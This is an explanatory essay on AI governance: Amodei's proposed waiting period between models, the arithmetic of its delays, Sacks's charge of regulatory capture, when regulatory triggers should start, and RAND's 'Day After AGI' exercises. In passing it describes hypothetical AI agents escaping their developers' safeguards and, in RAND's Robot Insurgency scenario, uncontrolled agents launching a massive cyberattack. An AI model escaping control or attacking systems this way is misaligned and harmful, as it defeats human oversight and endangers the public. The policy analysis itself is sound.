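Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists what he would put into law:

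- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- Companies wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop a stronger one.
- Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

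The waiting period is the most unusual of these because it targets the feedback loop in AI research directly. During the wait, a company can still use its previous model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days sets research back by

w × (1 − 1/k) days

A 90-day wait sets research back 30 days if the new model would make it 1.5 times as fast, and 81 days if the model would make it ten times as fast. The rule therefore sets research back most when a new model is a large advance, which is when Amodei most wants people to have time to check it.

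Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The difference matters if progress feeds on itself. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, AI's performance doubled in 12 months and each later doubling took three quarters as long as the one before. Suppose that every doubling requires a new model, built by the previous one. The sixth doubling would be the first to take less than 90 days, so a 90-day wait would start to slow progress once AI was 32 times as good as at the start. A 14-day wait wouldn't do so until the thirteenth doubling, when AI was about 4,000 times as good.

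In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and the new rule to slowing down to 85. Even six more generations of Claude would add only 84 days. Texas congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further than a longer wait and have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

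A company can also easily evade a wait of any length if it interprets the rule itself. Anthropic's rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as this work and what counts as research that makes models more capable. A better way to find a model's mistakes, for example, could serve both purposes. Anthropic also says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but outsiders never saw the original schedule. Embedded evaluators could check such claims if they had the same access as employees. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are already falling short of their promise to provide that access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

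### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. He argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

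The arithmetic supports him if the rules apply to everyone. If assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $40 billion, and 40 percent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. A threshold based on revenue or compute would remove most of this burden. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. But a high threshold would exempt smaller models, which also worry safety advocates, particularly when people can download them and strip their safeguards.

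Sacks had made a different objection in September. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, saying they set the pace and needed nobody's permission. He added that their liability for a damaging cyberattack already gave them a reason to be careful. He also claimed that METR, a likely evaluator, was too closely connected with Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent.

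Either company can slow down alone, but it then has to trust the other not to take its customers. Amodei argues that only a legal mandate can make everyone comply. He also opposes any weakening of liability, and thinks a company that follows the rules should still pay for harm it causes by carelessness. That is some evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, since an industry writing rules for its own benefit would probably ask for protection from lawsuits. The complaint about evaluators is harder to dismiss, but a law could address it by having the government choose and pay them.

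Congress had passed none of this by early December 2026. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people before companies prove that their safeguards work. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs. He considers it much less likely that strong rules would get the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a presidential veto.

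### When a rule has to start

A trigger is early enough only if it leaves people enough time to respond before the harm occurs. Political institutions are slow to respond, as Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT came out during those 40 months. If the latest dates hold, the last of the Act's high-risk duties will begin more than seven years after the proposal.

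Security rules therefore have to use a model's abilities as the trigger. Once a model can help a novice make a weapon, the first observed effect might be an attack, and an open-weight model with the same ability may follow in less than a year. Waiting for an observed effect would also be too late for loss of control, because an agent that has spread beyond its developer's machines has already escaped the safeguards on them. Rules that apply early enough to prevent harm will sometimes restrict a model that would have done none.

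Labour policy can more easily wait for effects to appear. Unemployment shows up in monthly figures, it usually builds over years, and a government can compensate people afterwards. Acting early is also wasteful if nobody knows which jobs will disappear. For example, a government that retrained thousands of translators as programmers in 2022 would have moved them into another occupation exposed to AI.

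How long a policy can wait depends on the speed of adoption. In the earlier example, the ratio of AI's share of the work to people's doubled every two years, so a trigger at 10 percent of the work would give about six years' notice before AI did half. If the ratio doubled every six months, the notice would shrink to 19 months, which is hardly enough to design a new benefit, pass it and hire people to run it. Governments could design and pass the scheme now but start payments only once unemployment reaches a set level, so the policy would still respond to effects.

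### What happened in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people might make such decisions in a crisis. Its "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and usually have 10 to 16 participants, many of whom play members of the US National Security Council. According to Girven, RAND had run 52 exercises by October 2025, using nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted government support.

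The participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first builder a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that it would have to bypass the government's normal procedures. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

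RAND didn't assign the definitions at random, so participants who already favoured a tough policy towards China may have chosen definitions that suited it. Still, a real council would also have had to decide whether the company had built AGI before deciding what to do about it, and participants said they needed a way to judge such technical claims.

In a second scenario, the definition mattered less. The *Infinite Potential* report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which a massive cyberattack turned out to come from AI agents that nobody controlled. Before participants knew this, they recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or somebody else. Many thought that if a rogue agent was responsible, it might already have spread too far for any effective response. They wanted the government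 to plan in advance how to find the compromised systems and shut them down.
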